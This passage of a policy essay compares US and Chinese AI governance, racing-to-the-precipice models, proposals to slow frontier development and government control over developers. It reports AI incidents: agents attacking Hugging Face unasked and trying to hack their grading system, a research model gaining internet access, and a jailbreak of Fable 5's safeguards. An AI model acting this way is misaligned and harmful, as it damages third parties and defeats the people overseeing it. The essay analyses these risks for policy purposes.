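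China had a similar failure at the start of the covid pandemic. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Local officials had reasons to prevent an early warning, even though national leaders had good reason to want one. An engineer who found that a prized Chinese model was evading its controls might face the same problem, especially if the company had promised the central government that it would catch up with the Americans.

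Censored models could make this worse. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when DeepSeek was asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, its answer supported suppressing protesting parents and justified limiting press coverage. Officials who relied on such a model to summarise local problems might hear even less bad news than they do now.

Managers in democracies also ignore warnings. In January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. A presidential commission heard witnesses in public and published its findings within five months, which helped NASA correct its mistakes before the next flight. Such openness is a great advantage when people can learn from an accident, but it would be much less useful if the first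 serious loss of control over an AI were impossible to recover from.

How well a government can stop dangerous AI depends on both its willingness to act and how many of the dangers it hears about. Suppose one government would order a halt in 90% of the cases it heard about, but heard about only 40% of the dangers. It would stop 36% of them. Another government that heard about 80% but acted on only half would stop 40%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a government could be much more willing to stop AI and still be no better at it.

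### What both countries did in 2026

Chinese leaders appear to be paying attention to AI risks. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models were beginning to slip out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered it the strongest warning of its kind in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation, with safety standards covering systems from development through use. An authoritative warning could make it safer for engineers to report problems, but the standards are still to come.

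Supporters of Shih's argument can also point to China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips and to court rulings that protect workers from being fired when AI takes over their jobs. Both probably slow Chinese AI a little. But they serve the government's aims of chip independence and social stability, so they are weak evidence of how the government would handle a dangerous model.

In the United States, the states have passed most of the binding safety rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million,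 a small sum for companies of that size. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The federal government gets early access to some models under a framework it calls voluntary.

These state laws mostly help bad news reach the public and do less to make anyone act on it. They therefore strengthen an existing American advantage more than they fix the weakness that Shih's argument implies.

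OpenAI, an American company, provides the best recent examples of a developer stopping work, and it made the decisions itself. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, then resumed with stricter containment. The pauses show that a leading American developer will give up days or weeks for safety, but not that it would give up months while its rivals carried on. A Chinese company might pause without telling anyone, so public announcements are an unreliable way to compare the countries.

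### Politics or being behind?

Chinese developers' technological lag cannot explain most of the censorship in their models. A shortage of chips gives a developer no reason to refuse a request about Beijing but grant the same request about Washington.

It could explain more of the safety gap. Testing takes staff and compute, and Chinese developers have much less compute to spare. Companies that are behind can also win users by publishing their models' weights, which makes the safeguards easy to remove. Mistral's poor result on propaganda shows that a developer in a democracy can have weak safeguards too. The difference between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2, which came out about a year apart under the same government, suggests that Chinese models need not fail such tests because of one-party rule. But the two models come from different companies, so comparing them is not a reliable way to measure progress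 over time.

Politics probably still affects safety through what the regulator checks. A Chinese company has to prove that its model refuses forbidden political questions, so a small safety team will work on that before it works on stopping the model from helping people make biological weapons. The government could change that quickly by requiring tests for other dangers.

Comparing Chinese models with Western ones of similar capability and openness would separate the two explanations better than comparing them with the leading American models. The timing of Western safety work also matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for dangerous capabilities only in late 2023, after they had become leading developers. If Chinese companies reach the frontier and still publish few safety results, politics will be the more likely reason.

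## Does the race itself matter more than who wins it?

In an AI race, each side speeds up AI development for fear that the other will get ahead. That fear may lead developers in any country to neglect safety. If racing makes loss of control over AI much more likely, how fast both sides develop it could matter more than which side develops advanced AI first.

### Why teams cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the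 losers took.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because the winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and the team gains *e* if that AI is its own. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ equals 1/*n*. What a team knows about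 capabilities changes the result:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = ∆/*e*, where ∆ is its lead over the second team.

In each case *s* cannot exceed 1. With µ set to 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as the strongest possible team has over the weakest. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

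| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

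Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams take the fewest risks when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to take them too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, revises this finding with a model in which a higher score makes a team more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. In this model, secrecy doesn't reliably make a race safer, because learning about rivals can reduce the danger when the teams turn out to be far apart and so have less reason to cut corners. It can increase the danger when they turn out to be close.

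These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's teams run a single race, cannot make agreements and have no government over them. The model's most useful result is the formula *s* = ∆/*e*, which applies when rivals can see how far ahead the leader is. The leader's level of safety (*s*) equals its lead (∆) divided by the enmity between teams (*e*). If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.6 leaves 40%. In the model, closer races are more dangerous, which people who want a large American lead also believe.

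### Comparing racing with slowing down

Whether a democracy should race depends on how bad it would be for an authoritarian state to lead safely. Score a safe democratic lead 1, loss of control 0 and a safe authoritarian lead *v*. In the terms of the race model, *v* is 1 − *e*. Suppose that racing gives the democracy a 90% chance of leading but carries a 30% risk of losing control, whoever leads. Slowing down cuts the risk to 15% but also cuts the democracy's chance of leading to 70%. The expected scores are:

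- racing: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 × *v* = 0.63 + 0.07*v*
- slowing: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.85 × *v* = 0.595 + 0.255*v*

Slowing is better once *v* exceeds about 0.19. Someone who thinks a safe authoritarian lead would be a fifth as good as a safe democratic one should just prefer to slow down, even though it triples China's chance of leading from 10% to 30%. All these figures are invented, and fairly small changes to them move the threshold a long way:

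| Change to the example | Slowing is better if *v* exceeds |
|---|---|
| no change | 0.19 |
| racing carries a 35% risk of losing control | −0.05 |
| slowing cuts that risk only to 25% | 0.68 |
| slowing leaves the democracy with an 85% chance of leading | −1.6 |

People who agree about China can still disagree about racing because they estimate the technical risk differently. The last row matters most for policy, because almost everyone would find a slowdown attractive if it gave up little of the lead.

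If *v* is below zero, a safe authoritarian lead is worse than losing control. At *v* = −1, racing scores 0.56 and slowing only 0.34. But if losing control means human extinction, a negative *v* implies that lasting rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than everyone dying. That might be true of a permanent regime of extreme cruelty. But a negative *v* is hard to reconcile with some defenders of an American lead's view that the average person's welfare under the party could be fairly high.

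Officials might act as if *v* were negative without defending that assumption. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI executive) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage at length.

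### War before anyone finishes

Rendall and colleagues attribute three risks to an American race for superintelligence: loss of control, the possibility that the United States loses, and war. The comparison above does not include the risk of war.

A race could make war more likely in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles and aircraft, and its abilities are harder to measure, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

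The most direct danger is a preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival's AI projects before the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that if one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would respond with spying, then covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres, and that no state would try because every state would expect this response.

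This kind of deterrence is less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a government would have to guess when a rival's ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. That government might also fail to stop the research, because cyberattacks may not be enough and bombs cannot destroy an algorithm that engineers have copied elsewhere.

Rendall and colleagues find reasons to doubt that either government would attack. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. There is also some precedent for restraint. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but they decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Still, governments do sometimes risk nuclear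 war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues also think an attack would be much more likely if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

China could hurt the United States without bombing its data centres by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of leading AI chips. This would hurt China less because it can already buy few of them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. So although a larger American lead could make the winner more careful, it could also make the period before the win more dangerous.

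### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want the leading country to be far enough ahead that it can slow down at the most dangerous point. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has also defended an American lead as a way to gain time for safety. In the race model, a leader with enmity of 1 automatically spends its entire lead on precautions.

That is because the teams in the model can do nothing else with a lead. A real company can use a lead to win customers and raise money, and a government can use one to build weapons.

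Companies have sometimes used a lead to work on safety. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and spent about half a year on testing and safety work before releasing it in March 2023. But in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within months and made competition much fiercer. By the time Anthropic released Claude the following March, it had lost the chance to be first.

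Companies probably learned from the experience that restraint is expensive. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or ["substantial chunks of our commercial lead"](#) for its mission.

That is the company's own account. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives it without figures, so outsiders cannot easily check it. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are better documented, but they delayed it by only days or weeks.

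It is also unclear whether the US government would use a lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on Washington treating safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has talked of global dominance in AI and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The plan also depends on China standing by while the United States pulls ahead.

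### What safety rules cost

Some precautions cost so little that nobody needs a big lead to afford them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of AI safety laws like California's and New York's. Testing for catastrophic dangers would cost perhaps $25 million, he estimates, for a company whose next big model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

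Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which these rules would reduce to about 9.8-fold. He considers a tenfold advantage worth one to two years, so on the same scale the rules would shorten the American lead by roughly three to six days.

Chip sales affect the US lead over China far more than safety rules do. By the projections Alexander cites, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large-scale legal sales could cut that ratio to about two. He therefore finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, who say they want to beat China, also support selling it chips.

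Safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. Better security at data centres keeps Chinese spies out as well as keeping the AI contained, and tracking chips would make it harder to smuggle them. Buchanan has made the related point that signals and air brakes allowed trains to go faster.

Alexander's estimate is convincing for the laws he describes, even if the true figure is several times higher, but it doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, a slowdown of that length would erase that lead.

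### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown of about that length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

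He believes that an extra year or two, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would go on training models but would take longer to test and align them (that is, to make them pursue what people intend). He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
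2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. The democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments that each side can verify.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without letting China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other measures he wants, including limits on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against distillation and theft. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

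That limit is tight because American companies lead by only four to eight months, so they could not take the year or two that Amodei wants without falling behind. They would have somewhat more time than the lead suggests, since slowing down would also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models through distillation. But most of the extra time would have to come from a longer lead or from China agreeing to slow down too.

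Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of. China could be ahead in robots and factories while the United States had the better models, and a better model does not produce drones without minerals, factories and trained soldiers. This is a practical problem for the plan because if companies may slow down only by the size of the lead, somebody has to measure it, and the lead varies widely from task to task.

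Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The criticism is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes allows for Chinese projects either losing control of their AI or keeping it and dominating the democracies. But Amodei does assume that American companies are carefully avoiding a loss of control, and the incidents that led him to write the essay are evidence against that.

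### Can American companies agree to slow down?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that companies should pace the development of frontier AI. Alberto reports in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

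On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which could include jointly delaying better products. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed, because companies may separately make similar decisions or express similar opinions. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a new law.

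Even a weak lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing release dates or training plans. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Caution is reasonable because firms legally allowed to agree to slow down could use that permission to keep out smaller rivals.

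The companies did sign a milder agreement at the White House in September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes one page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside evaluation and oversight by an independent board committee. The agreement contains no speed limit, and nobody can enforce it in court.

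A law would solve both problems, because it would bind every American developer without requiring them to agree with one another. In November Amodei outlined a law that would limit how far AI could improve itself without people and regulate the pace of frontier development. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, could benefit from rules that slowed its rivals, though the rules would slow Anthropic too.

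### Are the two countries racing for AGI?

American leaders often say they are in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. But the US government has not consistently followed that advice. It has let Nvidia apply to sell H200 chips to China, which a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do.

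The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weaker still. Rendall and colleagues see no public signs that Beijing is trying to get there before Washington, and they don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Alexander describes a different Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". China would accept models a year or two behind American ones while it built its own chip industry, and would try to win by using AI more widely in factories, drones and robots.

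Secret programmes leave few public signs, so this evidence cannot rule one out. Alexander wrote that China's leaders did not really believe in superintelligence, but the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 suggests that some now do. Leaders who take superintelligence seriously have a stronger motive both to race and to seek an agreement.

Much of the pressure on American companies comes from other American companies. OpenAI's closest competitors are Anthropic and Google, and it would lose customers to them long before it lost any to a Chinese developer four to eight months behind. In the race model, the United States therefore contains several teams, and a larger lead over China would not make them safer. An American law could reduce the danger from this domestic competition without China's consent, until Chinese developers caught up.

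### Could the United States and China agree to slow down?

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both sides announced the agreement (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026; Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). But before the meeting Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), and a week after it he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

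The United States and China went further in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, and said this would not affect the competition. On 20 November, Trump promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. The incident channel could help prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding, but nothing the two governments have announced would slow AI down.

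In the earlier example, if both countries slowed together, the democracy might keep its 90% chance of leading while the risk of losing control fell to 15%. That scores 0.765 + 0.085*v*, which beats racing unless *v* is below −9. If China cheated, the democracy would get the lower score for slowing alone. Someone who sets *v* at zero should therefore accept an agreement if China is at least 21% likely to keep it, while someone who sets *v* at −1 should require a likelihood of about 65%. Verification therefore matters more to people who are more afraid of an authoritarian lead.

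Arms control has both failed and succeeded. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and both countries destroyed the missiles it covered. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a similar job inside AI companies, but it is hard to imagine rival governments giving each other's inspectors that much access to their most valuable software.

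Inspectors could check hardware more easily. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a treaty could limit how many chips each side ran. Location trackers and visits to data centres could help enforce the limit. China would probably object to a limit that made the American advantage permanent. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. China might ask for more chips in return, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls in any deal.

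Hardware limits would also weaken over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available machines. A treaty might therefore give people years to learn how to control advanced AI, but they would still have to learn it.

They think cooperation on safety research could succeed even if a treaty failed, because neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Sharing safety methods requires no inspections and could protect everyone if China finished first. But unlike the nuclear locks, a method that makes AI reliably obey its developers would also help the Communist Party build more obedient tools of repression.

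## Can governments control the companies that build AI?

An agreement between two governments to slow AI down would work only if each could make its own companies comply. Anything else a government might do about AI also depends on that power. How a country chooses its officials matters much less if they cannot direct the developers.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann divided state power into two kinds. Despotic power is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout society. A medieval emperor could have a courtier killed on a whim but might struggle to tax a village a month's ride away. A modern democracy has less despotic power, but it can deduct income tax from most people's wages before they receive the money.

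In Mann's terms, the United States has little despotic power and a lot of infrastructural power, while China has a lot of both. Despotic power lets officials give an AI developer an order without a law or a court behind them. Infrastructural power lets them make the order work as intended, which requires them to understand the models.

### American control over new models

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation. It changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. An early draft of the resulting executive order gave the government access to new models for 90 days before release. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some objected that reviews would slow American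 companies in the race with China, and others feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, which Just Security argues the administration could not lawfully have imposed without a statute.

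Ten days later the government found another way to stop a release. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports Sacks as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

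The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor, already known and ones that other public models could find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model whose safeguards another part rated very highly.

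The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It had used such letters to block chip sales, but never to control access to a model. Rozenshtein explains that people who use Fable over the internet never receive its weights, and that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote use. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the control category meant for model weights also disappeared when the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. No court considered these issues, because Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated.

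The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos on 26 June, and it lifted the controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute. The company had reasons besides safety to cooperate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and investors might hesitate to buy into a company whose products officials could switch off.

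OpenAI gave in to the government without being ordered to. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead released the model to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had requested the limit, and that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

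### Is this licensing?

In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner (2026) argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never approved. In his view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and companies "volunteer" because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner works for a think tank close to the Democrats, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June. A Lawfare article from October, *The Many Open Questions*, discusses the system's unexplained rules.

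The argument is convincing about how much power the government has gained, but in some ways the new system protects companies less than a normal licence would. Licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration finished its framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner points out that officials could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to find out while the rules are secret.

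The government can publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long stated publicly how strong an encryption product or how fast a processor must be before a company needs permission, while officials keep their own methods classified. The government could publish a similar threshold for AI. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. Days before the June letter arrived, Amodei had called for a power to block unsafe models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

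The administration has been much gentler about the companies' internal controls. In September, six technology companies signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who chooses the outside auditors or what standards they apply. The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

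### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The longest test of the government's power over a developer concerns military contracts. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

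The government would not accept the two exceptions. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. A war with Iran began the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude in it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, his department then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors could not use them in work for the department. Other federal agencies could still buy Claude.

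Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that this did not describe a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract. The judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

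On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives make no difference. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. The judges also rejected the company's claim of retaliation.

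Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could be used against any government contractor. This is a serious worry because every leading American developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to reject the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation was still in force then.

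The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can forbid a particular use of AI, but nobody elected Amodei. A private company that can decide which lawful operations its software will support can overrule elected officials, possibly during a war. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with different politics refused, for example, to help defend an ally.

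Anthropic's best argument is that the law has not kept up with AI, so "all lawful uses" includes some that no legislature has properly considered. A company in a free country can also normally decline a sale. Refusals have protected democracies before, as when South Korean soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly in 2024. A model that refuses to compile files on millions of citizens could offer similar protection, but a single company decides what every copy of Claude will refuse, whereas the soldiers decided for themselves.

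Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits, or others, into law. Until then, the government's demand is easier to defend than its punishment of the company. The Pentagon could have simply bought from a competitor, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work within a day of the move against Anthropic. The designation also forced other companies to stop using Claude in their military work. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

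Officials penalised Anthropic in March because Claude refused too much and in June because Fable refused too little. These positions are consistent if the government wants to decide for itself what a model will refuse.

### How China directs its AI companies

No Chinese court would be likely to rule against the leadership as the California judge ruled against the Pentagon. The Chinese state also has more ways to influence a company from the inside:

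- Party rules call for a cell in any company with at least three party members. By the party's own count, 73% of private companies had one in 2017. A cell can pass on instructions and report on managers, although some do little more than hold study sessions.
- The state buys small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021 a fund backed by the internet regulator took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and filled one of its three board seats.
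- Public AI services have to register before they launch. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over both the products and what they may say.
- Government agencies are large customers, and new state-funded data centres have to use domestic chips.
- Officials tell companies informally what to buy. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

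This informal guidance resembles the American letter of June 2026, since officials can direct it at particular companies without having to publish it. Chinese companies know they can be punished for ignoring it. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Just over a year later, Didi had left the New York exchange and regulators had fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion.

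Companies still have some freedom, mainly because the party's goal of making them depend on Chinese technology conflicts with its goal of having models that can compete with American ones. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. ByteDance and Alibaba also kept seeking Nvidia chips while Beijing promoted domestic ones.

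A company can also try to leave the country. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then opened a review of the deal, so moving abroad had not put Manus beyond the government's reach.

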